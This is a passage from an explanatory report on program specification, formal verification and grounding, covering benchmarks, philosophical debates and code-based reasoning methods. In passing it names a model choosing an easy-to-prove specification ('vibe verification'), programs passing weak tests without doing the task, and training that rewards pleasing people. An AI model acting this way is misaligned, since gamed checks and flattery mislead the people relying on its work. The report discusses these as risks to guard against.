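The agreement check in SysMoBench suggests a remedy, which is to run the specification as well as the program. VeriContest, a benchmark of programming problems by Xie and colleagues, does this with a check named Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good postcondition accepts 7 and rejects everything else. The postcondition "at least 0" accepts 0, so the check catches it. "In the list" rejects 0 and 8 but accepts 5, so the check catches it only if the incorrect outputs include another number from the list, such as 5.

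Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full set of checks, including this one, to 1,316 of their programs that had proofs and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. Most of the other 781 probably had a flaw in the specification rather than the code, since the code had already passed the hidden tests. So a program can be correct even when its proof establishes less than the user thinks.

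Checks like this have the same weakness as tests, because they cover a limited number of cases. But they complement a proof. A few well-chosen outputs can expose a bad postcondition, and once the postcondition is good, the proof establishes that the program meets it on all the inputs nobody tried.

An existing program can serve as the reference for checking a formal description of it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Anthropic's project did something similar with a small interpreter for part of the Python language. Claude proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of Python's behaviour. Because Python's manual is written mostly in English, the team also compared the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results matched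 in 99.95% of cases and that the rest were known edge cases.

Another option is to prove that a new program always gives the same results as an old one. Fonseca mentions in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic did this for a faster version of a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. This approach doesn't require a new specification, but any mistakes that remain in the old program will also be in the new one.

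For a new program, someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the user said. A second model can help. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes CriticLean, in which a model trained as a critic rejects unfaithful translations and the first model tries again. This raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 38% to 84%. But in one study of specifications for Rust programs, cited by Tolmach and Klaus, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

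GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, has people decide what counts as correct. Its designers worry about what they call "vibe verification", where a model writes its own specification and picks one that is easy to prove. A team first states its intentions in plain language. The tool then reads the code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a document that two people must approve. It turns what it can into formal conditions in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and proves that the code meets them. Tests cover the rest, such as user interfaces and code from other companies, and the tool labels every result as proved or tested.

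This puts people's time where the verifier can't help. But the reviewers approve the plain-language document, so they could still miss a mistake in its translation into Verus or a gap in the document itself. For example, a program that never gives anyone a token would satisfy the tool's sample intention, "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", even though admin accounts need tokens to use their powers.

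## Whether running a program ties it to the world

Formal verification checks a program against a specification, which is also a text, so it doesn't establish that a heating program will warm a room. Whether the program's symbols refer to anything in that room is a question of referential grounding, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s. Researchers can separately measure whether the model that wrote the program can predict what the code does.

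### Learning from text alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually takes one person's place.

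The octopus handles small talk well. When the other person describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages got that reply before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

Bender and Koller give a programming example in which the meaning of a Java program is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. A model is trained on all the valid Java code on GitHub, but not on any inputs or outputs. They expect the model to fail if asked to run a program, because the code doesn't specify how to execute it. They admit that the test is unfair, and say that this is their point.

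Real code often comes with tests, such as a line asserting that a function for finding the number closest to the average returns 5 when given 1, 1, 3, 5 and 20. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from such tests, but only if its developer first equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) works out how much assertions could teach in principle. A hypothetical learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. It must then label every expression so that a computer could use the labels to determine whether any two expressions are equal in any context.

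This is possible when an expression has the same value everywhere, as in plain arithmetic. To label 2+6, the learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals 2+6. If the first match is "8", and "8" is the ninth string on the list, then 2+6 gets the label 9, and so does 5+3. The learner has learned only which expressions are equivalent, not what eight is. Harnad's Chinese-only dictionary also provides only equivalences between expressions.

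Variables can make the task impossible. Merrill and colleagues use programs like this one:

```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has an ordinary number in place of `n`. `M` is a constant that the learner doesn't know, and it may be infinite. The learner has to work out whether `leq()` always has the same value as `True`. Suppose it has asked about every `n` up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. `M` could be 1,001, in which case the two differ from the next number onwards, or infinite, in which case they never differ. Asking about more numbers doesn't settle this, because `M` could always be a larger finite number.

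In the proof, a single mistake on any number counts as failure. If `n` is at most a million, about 20 questions are enough, since each one can halve the range where `M` might lie. A person who could ask only these questions would also fail the unlimited version. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that is right about nearly all the code people write. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

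### Looking for the robot inside the model

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program was a list of six to ten instructions, such as `move` or `turnRight`, without loops or conditions. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the scene before and after it ran. The model was trained only to predict the next piece of text. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

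The training text never showed the grid partway through a run. To test whether the model tracked it anyway, Jin and Rinard trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After each instruction, the probe predicted which way the robot was facing, its distance from the starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The simplest probe averaged 63.2% and the most complex one 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

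However, the model's activity may contain only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe may have learned to run those instructions itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean. Their "flip" rules swap left and right. Their "adversarial" rules change every instruction, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. They reran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes on the original activity. If that activity contained only the grid and the instructions, the new probes should have done as well as the first ones.

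| Probe | Real rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse every time, so the model's activity does seem to reflect the real rules. But the most complex probe still scored 76.1% on rules the model had never come across, which suggests that much of its 82.3% score came from the probe's own computation. The flip results are close to the originals, but this is a weak objection to the model reflecting the real rules, because without obstacles a flipped path is a mirror image of the real one and a probe could easily convert between them.

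The model wasn't learning from code alone, because the pairs of grids served the same purpose as Bender and Koller's tests. But nobody had given it a way to interpret those grids, which Bender and Koller had thought a model would need. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple probes also find representations of programs in models trained as coding agents.

### Predicting what a program returns

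A more direct test is to ask a model what a program will return. In 2021, Austin and colleagues' largest model mostly failed this test, and it did better when given two examples of a program's behaviour (27.2% correct) than when given the code itself (16.4%). Only the code fully determines the output, so the researchers concluded that the model wasn't really interpreting the code.

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on records of over 120 million Python functions as they ran. Each record lists the local variables after every line. In a trial with smaller models, adding this kind of data raised accuracy on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict the outputs of 800 short functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The models fixed about the same share of real software problems, 18.6% before and 18.4% after. Training on these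 records can therefore make a model much better at predicting what code does without improving its ability to repair code.

The full-size model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval when it reasoned in words first. It also correctly judged, in about 94% of cases, whether small programs would ever stop. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Qwen3-32B, an ordinary reasoning model, did just as well on that test, so records of running programs are not the only way to learn this. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) cites a similar study in which models came close to specialised tools at judging whether programs stop, but often failed to support the judgement with a proof that a machine would accept.

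*Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that models get high scores like these by piecing together a program's state from patterns in familiar code, not by simulating the program, and that they fail when the code looks unfamiliar. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) in effect tested this in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* by changing CRUXEval's inputs and, separately, its code. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% on the original inputs to 79.6% on changed ones, and to 75.8% when the researchers gave the variables unrelated names. It was right on all ten changed inputs for only 56% of the programs. These results fit the explanation in *Thinking Machines*, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on the changed inputs and 98.4% with the new names, which is hard to explain if it relies on familiar wording.

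The settings may explain part of GPT-5.2's drop, because Spiess and colleagues used each company's defaults, and models differ in how much they reason by default. Prompt wording also mattered. When a changed input made a program crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 14.8% of the time, but this rose to 80.6% when the prompt mentioned that programs might raise errors.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested models on longer programs, mostly programming contest solutions. They gave each program a short input and a long one. One program's loop runs 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The models, which could not run any code, also had to give the values of certain variables partway through the loop and just after it.

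| Model | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

The long inputs also involve larger numbers and longer answers, so length alone may not cause the drop. The questions about variables require a stricter answer format, too. Even so, the models can clearly predict much of what code does, mainly by working through the steps. But on one routine from a real software library, the best model got 6 of 120 questions right and the others got none right.

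*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that, contrary to earlier findings, models can also be trained to reliably predict what their own programs will do. Bender and Koller's prediction about Java may still be right for a model that never sees an input or an output, but current models see many of both. In practice, a language model can therefore learn most of what they meant by the meaning of a program, which is a function from inputs to outputs. That function does not determine what the inputs and outputs are about.

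### A sensor that always reads 21

Here is a heating program:

```python
temperature = read_sensor()
if temperature < 18:
    start_heating()
```

Suppose a Python program turns on the heating when a sensor reads below 18 degrees. If the sensor is stuck at 21 while the room is at 9, the interpreter follows Python's rules exactly and leaves the heating off. A model that predicts this has correctly predicted what the program does, even though the room needs heating.

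Some researchers have hoped that procedures could explain how words get their meaning. William Woods introduced this idea, called procedural semantics, to computational linguistics in the late 1960s and early 1970s (Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat, 1995, *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics*). In it, the meaning of a sentence is a procedure that a computer can carry out. "Which rooms are cold?" might become a program that goes through a list of rooms, looks up each temperature and prints the rooms below 18 degrees.

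The approach worked well enough for several systems that answered questions from databases, and *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning* (Woods, 1981) applied it to understanding language more generally. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird compared understanding a sentence to compiling a program, after which the listener can decide whether to run it. This has some appeal as psychology, because a person can understand "close the window" and refuse to do it.

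However, Fernandes and colleagues point out that nobody had completely defined the theory's procedures. The published accounts depended heavily on how the programming language Lisp worked, so part of an English question's meaning was whatever Lisp did with it. Fernandes and colleagues supplied the missing definition in 1995, but even a complete definition doesn't connect the procedures to any rooms.

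### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked procedural semantics in his 1978 essay *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother*. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, lists the essay among Fodor's many campaigns and says it targeted AI in general and procedural semantics in particular.

Fodor's argument starts from the instructions a compiler produces, which concern only the machine. The heating program becomes something like "copy the number at this address, compare it with 18, and jump to another instruction if it is not smaller". These instructions aren't about warmth, and the same ones would pick out children under 18 from a list of ages. If the compiled program is the meaning of "the room is cold", then the sentence is about memory addresses, which is plainly wrong. If the compiled program is about the room, compiling can't have made it so, because translation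 only carries over existing meaning.

The procedure can reach past a memory address by calling `read_sensor()`, but then the sensor's physical connection to the room is what ties the procedure to the world, and a theory of meaning has to explain that connection. Fodor also thought that procedural semantics confused what a sentence means with how someone checks it. If "the room is cold" just means that the procedure finds a reading below 18, then the room with the jammed sensor isn't cold, even at 9 degrees. People would say that the procedure got it wrong, so they must mean something by "cold" that doesn't depend on the procedure.

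This objection is strong against the claim that running a program is enough to give its symbols a reference, but weaker against the claim that procedures contribute to meaning. Someone who knows how to check whether a room is cold knows something useful about the word "cold", even if that isn't its whole meaning.

### Sensors, history and reference

Harnad's answer to the symbol grounding problem is that a system needs some basic symbols that it can connect to things by sorting what it perceives, and it can then build other symbols from these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes will recognise the first zebra they see if they have been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. On this account, a working sensor gives `temperature` at least the beginnings of a link to the room, and that link breaks if the sensor jams.

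If the link is broken, the reading of 21 is no longer about the room, so it can't be wrong about the room. This is puzzling, because anyone who finds the fault will say the reading is wrong. A stopped clock raises the same puzzle, because it still shows a time, but the wrong one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's approach can handle this because it considers a system's history as well as its present connections. On a view of this kind, the sensor's function is to report the room's temperature because people made and installed it for that, and this remains its function when it jams. The reading of 21 is then a false report about the room. If an electrician moves the working sensor into the fridge by mistake, the reading follows the fridge's temperature, but the sensor's function is still to report the room's. The sensor's history seems to explain why the reading is an error better than the reading's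 present cause does.

They argue that language models can acquire such links too, without cameras or bodies. The training text connects the models to the world indirectly, because people who lived in the world wrote it. Developers then train the model on human judgements of its answers, and those judgements depend partly on whether the answers are true. This can give the model's internal states the job of carrying information about the world, just as installation gave the sensor its job. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they think some models can get this far in limited domains without human judgements. They don't claim that the models understand language, so the paper asks what referential grounding is worth.

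A statement has to refer to the world before it can be true or false, but referring to the world doesn't make it true. A jammed sensor's reading can refer to a room's temperature and still be 12 degrees off. The argument that training connects a model's states to the world also depends on what the training rewards. Human judges sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their judgments could give a model's states the function of pleasing people. Training on tests raises the same problem for code. If the tests check only made-up numbers, passing them gives a variable no particular connection to any room, whatever the variable is called.

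Bender and Koller would probably not accept this as meaning in their sense, since a connection through other people's text doesn't let the octopus find a coconut. The two sides partly disagree about what "meaning" should cover, and no test of a model's outputs is likely to settle that. Both agree that a link to the world has to come from somewhere other than the text. Running the program doesn't supply that link either, unless it takes in something from outside, and even that input may be worth little, as the jammed sensor shows.

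### The moon over Greenland

Proofs have a similar limit. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened his 1985 essay *The Limits of Correctness* with a false alarm from October 1960. An American early-warning system in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

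Proving the software correct might not have helped. Smith points out that a program acts in the world through a model, a simplified picture of what there is and what matters about it. The specification rests on the same kind of model. A proof shows only that the program matches the specification, so it can succeed even if neither accounts for the moon. Mathematicians have a detailed theory of how formal descriptions relate to models, but according to Smith, there is no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. Models also have to leave things out, because one that included everything would be useless to anyone who had to act.

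The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as a mathematical object from a program as a cause of what happens in a physical computer. People can prove theorems about the mathematical object because it runs on an abstract machine whose behaviour follows from definitions. A program's effects in a physical computer depend on chips, wires and electricity, and only observation can show how those behave. Observation never gives the certainty of a proof, so Fetzer concluded that proof alone could not verify what a program does on a physical computer.

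In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's new Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. A correct proof about a program that used division would not have protected anyone who ran it on that chip. The fault was in the chip's design, and engineers can also prove things about designs, but they then rely on a description of the chip's circuits instead of a description of its instructions. Further proofs can change which description they rely on, but they still need observation to check that it matches the physical chip.

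Ten computer scientists signed a letter attacking the journal for printing Fetzer's article, and complained that he had misunderstood the purpose of verification. They wanted to find errors and make programs more reliable, and did not claim that a proof guarantees how a physical machine will behave. The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position in 1989, comparing verification to applied mathematics. In both, he argued, a proof about a model is useful to the extent that the model fits, and people go wrong when they mistake the model for the thing itself.

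These replies largely concede Fetzer's main point but deny that it is a reason to give up on proofs, which seems right. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also relies on a model of steel, and the calculation is still useful. The dispute was mostly about how much the word "verified" implies. Readers still overestimate it when they take it to cover the hardware, the sensors or the outside world. Even some of the software may fall outside the proof, as in the recent case of a verified compression library whose runtime contained a buffer overflow.

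### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply proofs to the effects that AI systems have on the world, which is where Smith and Fetzer saw the limit of proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare AI with critical infrastructure, which has to meet high safety standards. They argue that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their systems' safety.

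The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be probabilistic, and the world model can include its own uncertainty. The proposal therefore confines the gap between model and world to the world model, where people can examine it.

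How much this achieves is easiest to see with the heating program. Suppose the specification is that the pipes must not freeze, and the world model assumes that the sensor always works. A verifier could accept a proof that the pipes are safe, and the jammed sensor would freeze them anyway. A better model gives the sensor a 1% chance of jamming each winter. The designer now installs three sensors and has the program use the middle reading, which can be badly wrong only if at least two of them jam. If they fail independently, the chance of that is

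3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one winter in 3,400. But if all three share a power supply, and every failure starts there, they jam together and the chance is still one winter in 100. The proof is equally valid in both cases. Only someone who looks at the wiring, or at records of earlier failures, can tell which figure applies.

People can do that for a boiler, but critics doubt that they can do it for the AI dangers that worry people most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to prove strong claims about such threats, or measure its current state accurately enough to apply the model. A proof that a certain DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would need a model of what it does in a human body.

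A defender can reply that a useful model may leave out most of the detail if it errs on the side of caution. A laboratory does not need to simulate cells to refuse to make any sequence that resembles a known pathogen. Such a rule makes the proof easier but weaker, since it would miss a dangerous sequence that resembles no known pathogen and block some harmless ones. The system can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens and stop when they differ, as one of the game-playing agents did. That limits the damage from a bad model, but only where a first mistake is survivable.

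The proposal looks most promising for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers already model and test, such as a controller for part of a power grid. It looks least promising for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because no equations reliably predict what a conversation will lead someone to do.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme on these lines in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. Of the three parts, proof-writing has improved the most since then, as the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries and the work on Signal's code show. Both results concern software and assume nothing about the physical world beyond a description of a processor. Agents such as Tycho can now write world models for small games, where the rules are fixed and a wrong guess wastes a few moves. The safety specification may be the hardest part, because it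 requires an exact definition of harm, and people who agree that something is harmful often can't say exactly why.

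## Tasks that no exact specification covers

When a task depends on a concept like harm, nobody can say exactly what counts as an error. A program can still do part of the task, but people can easily misjudge how much, because code that contains a vague judgement looks as exact as code for a calculation.

### Four obstacles to an exact specification

Some tasks depend on fuzzy concepts, such as sarcasm. Most people hear the sarcasm in "lovely weather" during a downpour, but no known list of words or patterns picks out all sarcastic remarks and nothing else. A developer can still ask people to label a few hundred remarks and measure how often a program agrees with them. This provides evidential grounding without a definition, although people will disagree about borderline remarks.

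People can disagree about the standard a task should meet. Suppose a council wants a fair summary of 200 letters about a new road, 180 in support and 20 from people who would lose their homes. One reader thinks a fair summary gives each side space in proportion to its letters, while another thinks the people with most to lose deserve equal space. Either rule would be easy to code, but collecting more labelled summaries wouldn't settle which to use, because the two readers would label the same summary differently.

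In design, people often discover the requirements as they work. A client asks an architect for a bright kitchen, sees the first drawing, and realises that she doesn't want the sink visible from the front door. A test written before she saw the drawing would have approved it. Rittel and Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that planning problems have no definitive formulation, because understanding the problem depends on having some idea of the solution.

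Lawmakers also deliberately write some rules that require judgement. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, treats this as a choice about when to decide what the law allows. A speed limit settles in advance how fast drivers may go, while "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards.

Better translation into logic can fix a clear requirement that someone has stated badly, but it can't remove any of these obstacles.

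### A benefit rule with an exact half and a vague half

Take an invented rule: "A claimant is entitled to a hardship payment for any month in which they earned less than £900 and made reasonable efforts to find work." The first half is easy to code:

```python
def low_income(earnings):
    return sum(earnings) < 900
```

This function applies the same rule to every claimant. A claimant passes with earnings of £899 but not £900, and a tester can check both cases. The law still has to define earnings, for example whether they include wages that arrive a month late.

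The second half contains no number, so a programmer has to invent one:

```python
def reasonable_efforts(applications):
    return applications >= 5
```

Suppose Ana applied for three jobs she could do while caring for her dying father, and got two interviews. Ben, who has no medical training, sent the same one-line application for a surgeon's post to five hospitals. A tribunal would probably accept Ana's efforts and reject Ben's, but the function does the opposite.

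The programmer can lower the required number of applications for carers and ignore applications for jobs the claimant can't do. But the next claimant may have spent the month retraining, or live in a town whose only large employer has just closed. The "reasonable efforts" test requires an official to consider whatever is relevant, including circumstances nobody listed. The function applies a different legal test, however many exceptions it contains. It also gives claimants a reason to send five worthless applications, much as training on weak tests rewards programs that pass them without doing the task correctly.

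Counting applications might still be good policy. It is cheap and predictable, and the result doesn't depend on which official handles the claim. Under Kaplow's analysis, rules are better than standards when similar cases come up often, because the cost of working out the rule is spread over many decisions. But in a democracy the choice between a rule and a standard belongs to the legislature, and a programmer who picks five as the number of applications has changed the law, probably without anyone noticing.

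The program can instead take the judgement as an input:

```python
entitled = low_income(earnings) and official_accepts_efforts
```

Fixed rules now determine the result from the two findings, and an official who can question the claimant and give reasons makes the second finding.

### What happened when people coded the law

Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues (1986) handled vague terms in a similar way in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They turned a large part of the Act into logical rules, and where the Act used a phrase such as "good character", a program could prompt its user to say whether the condition held.

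Code works well when a law is essentially a calculation. In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko present a programming language for such laws. They used it to code the rules for French family benefits and found a bug in the official software.

Even a numerical rule may need interpretation. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that issued speeding tickets. The programmers had the car's speed and the speed limits, but some of their programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. A driver who speeds for five minutes has arguably committed one offence, but a program that checks every second counts 300. Giving one group a specification that lawyers had reviewed reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

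Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a wrong calculation can do. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often divided annual income by 26. The division was exact, but the resulting average could differ from what the person earned in any given fortnight. Someone who earned nothing for half the year and 26,000 dollars in the other half appeared to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so benefits they had correctly received while unemployed looked like overpayments. The government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

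### Letting a model run the lines that Python can't

A program can also take its vague judgements from a language model. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, describe a system in which a model answers a question by writing a program that may call functions nobody has defined, such as `is_sarcastic`. The system then goes through the program line by line. In their example, it counts like this:

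1. The first line sets `answer` to 0, and Python runs it.
2. The second line adds the result of `is_sarcastic("you don't say")`. Python fails because the function doesn't exist, so the system gives the model the question, the earlier lines and the current values. The model writes the new value, `answer = 1`.
3. The third line adds 1. Python runs it and gets 2.

The additions that Python performs keep their computational grounding, but the step from 0 to 1 is the model's opinion.

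BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks chosen because language models found them difficult. The method scored 84% on it with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, which was 12 points more than chain-of-thought prompting. With GPT-4 it scored 91%. Removing either the interpreter or the model's simulation lowered the score. The method came close to 100% on tasks such as long arithmetic expressions, which are much easier to work out in code than in words.

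A program can count a model's judgements exactly and still give a badly wrong total if those judgements are unreliable. Suppose 10 of 100 remarks are sarcastic, and the model correctly flags 9 of them (90%) but wrongly flags 9 of the other 90 (10%). The program adds these up correctly and reports 18 sarcastic remarks instead of 10.

If people have labelled a sample of remarks and measured those two error rates, they can correct the total. Call the true share of sarcastic remarks p. The share that the program reports is

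0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18

which gives p = 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1, the true figure. The correction comes from the labels, and it fails if the model makes different errors on new text.

Chain of Code hands a line to the model whenever Python raises an error, whether the line calls an undefined function or contains an ordinary bug. Python would normally stop at a missing price or a division by zero, but here the model may fill in a plausible value and let the program continue, so the user doesn't see an error message. A safer version could let the model simulate only functions that the program marks as judgements.

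### Programs that no interpreter runs

CoGEX, described in *Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search* (Weir, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024), doesn't use an interpreter. It trains models to write a Python function and then write out what the function would return. For example, a function that forms plurals might call `find_pluralization_rule`, which has a name but no code, and the model fills in the result using what it has learned about English.

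To adapt the model to a task, the system generates 300 candidate programs and compares them on 700 labelled examples. It then applies the best one, or takes a vote among the best three. Here are results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with three programs, compared with the better of two ordinary ways of using the same model:

| Task | Ordinary method | CoGEX |
|---|---|---|
| Adding large numbers | 44.5% | 63.9% |
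| Tracking coin flips | 63.8% | 69.5% |
| Sorting words | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Questions about social situations | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 63.4% | 64.0% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 92.4% | 92.1% |

CoGEX did better than the ordinary methods on eight of the nine tasks, but most of the large gains came on tasks that an interpreter could do almost perfectly. It still got more than a third of the additions wrong. Functions were left undefined to handle questions about social situations and common sense, but on those it gained about two points or less. In this report's terms, the programs have evidential grounding, because the search compares them with known answers, but no computational grounding. The ordinary methods didn't search for a good prompt in the same way, so some of the gain may come from the search rather than from writing in code.

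CodePlan uses code only as an outline. In *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-Form Planning*, Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024) took two million questions and answers from the web and had a small model summarise the logic of each answer in pseudocode, which looks like Python but doesn't have to run. They then trained other models to write such a plan before answering in prose. Across 13 sets of tasks, these models scored on average 25.1% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the same answers without plans.

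The researchers also trained a version that wrote executable code and let an interpreter produce the answer. It did best on SVAMP, which contains simple word problems. The plans did better on MATH, which contains harder problems, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages. On MATH and MuSiQue, the executable version did worse even than training without plans. Part of the reason may be bad code, since a pilot study had found that models struggled to write executable plans for varied tasks. An interpreter also has little to calculate when a question depends on understanding a passage.

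Plans in pseudocode also beat plans in English, by 27.2% on symbolic puzzles and 4% on mathematics, again in relative terms. To find out why, the researchers measured how hard each kind of text was for the model to predict, with lower numbers meaning easier:

| Form of plan | Writing the plan | Writing the answer from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.351 | 0.337 |
| Pseudocode | 0.237 | 0.347 |

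Pseudocode plans were easier to write but no easier to follow. CodePlan suggests that code is more concise and that models see far more code than written plans in training. Nothing forces the answer to follow the plan, so the method has no more computational grounding than a chain of thought.

### Programs that call a model

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab use code to organise many small judgements. Their system stores a long document as a variable in a Python session, so the main model doesn't have to read it all at once. The model writes code that searches the document, cuts it into pieces and sends some of them to separate language-model calls. Python collects the replies, and the main model can then write more code or give its answer.

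Suppose a user has 3,000 questions from a website and wants to know which subject is most common. The central lines might be:

```python
labels = [ask_model("Which subject?", q) for q in questions]
answer = mode(labels)
```

Python guarantees that every question gets one label and that `mode` returns the most common label. A model that reads all 3,000 questions at once could skip some or lose count. But a model still assigns each label, so Python can't guarantee that the labels are correct. The main model also decides how to divide the work, and it may save time by writing code that looks only for certain words.

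The OOLONG benchmark requires many small classifications of this kind across a long text. GPT-5-mini with the method gave more than twice as many correct answers as the larger GPT-5 did when it read the text directly. The comparison supports using code for bookkeeping, but it doesn't show that the individual judgements improved.

### Splitting a judgement into a rubric

A rubric divides one vague judgement into narrower checks with points attached. For the council's summary, it might award 5 points for including the residents' main objection, award 3 for giving the number of letters on each side, and subtract 4 for a claim found in none of the letters. A summary that includes the objection, leaves out the numbers and includes such a claim scores 5 − 4 = 1 of 8 possible points, or 12.5%.

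The arithmetic has computational grounding, and a program could also look for the numbers 180 and 20, but a model has to judge whether the summary states the main objection. People chose the checks and the points, so the dispute about fairness is now a dispute about the rubric. That is an improvement, because the residents can see that the rubric gives no credit for equal space and object to that, which is easier than arguing with a bare score of 6 out of 10 for fairness.

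OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench (2025). Doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a language model decides which criteria each answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained models on rubric scores. These models scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall rating. HealthBench also uses a model to apply rubrics, so the result shows that training on rubrics helps a model satisfy rubrics. A sceptic would want doctors to compare the answers without seeing any criteria.

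### Bugs that break an unwritten rule

Ordinary software can also lack a complete specification. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates rules that every program should follow, such as using memory safely, from rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". The no-crash proofs for 123 libraries concern the first kind, so one requirement could cover them all. A program that breaks one of its own rules may run smoothly and return a wrong result. No general automatic check can find this kind of mistake, called a logic bug, because the rule differs from program to program and often nobody has written it down.

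Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a language model to look for these bugs and found that the simplest worked best. The test used 21 known bugs in four programs, including the database SQLite and the image-reading library image-png. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code and had to find an input that triggered the bug (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). In half of the trials, it also received the rule the code violated. Each method had three runs per bug.

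| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on algebraic symbols instead of particular values to work out which inputs lead to which execution paths. When given the rule, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code for this method, but the symbolic engine confirmed only two.

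The two successful methods rely on a model reading code and reasoning about what the code should do, much of it in prose. This counts against the idea that executable methods are always better at finding errors. The informal proofs found eight bugs without the rule and all 21 with it, so most of the difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do.

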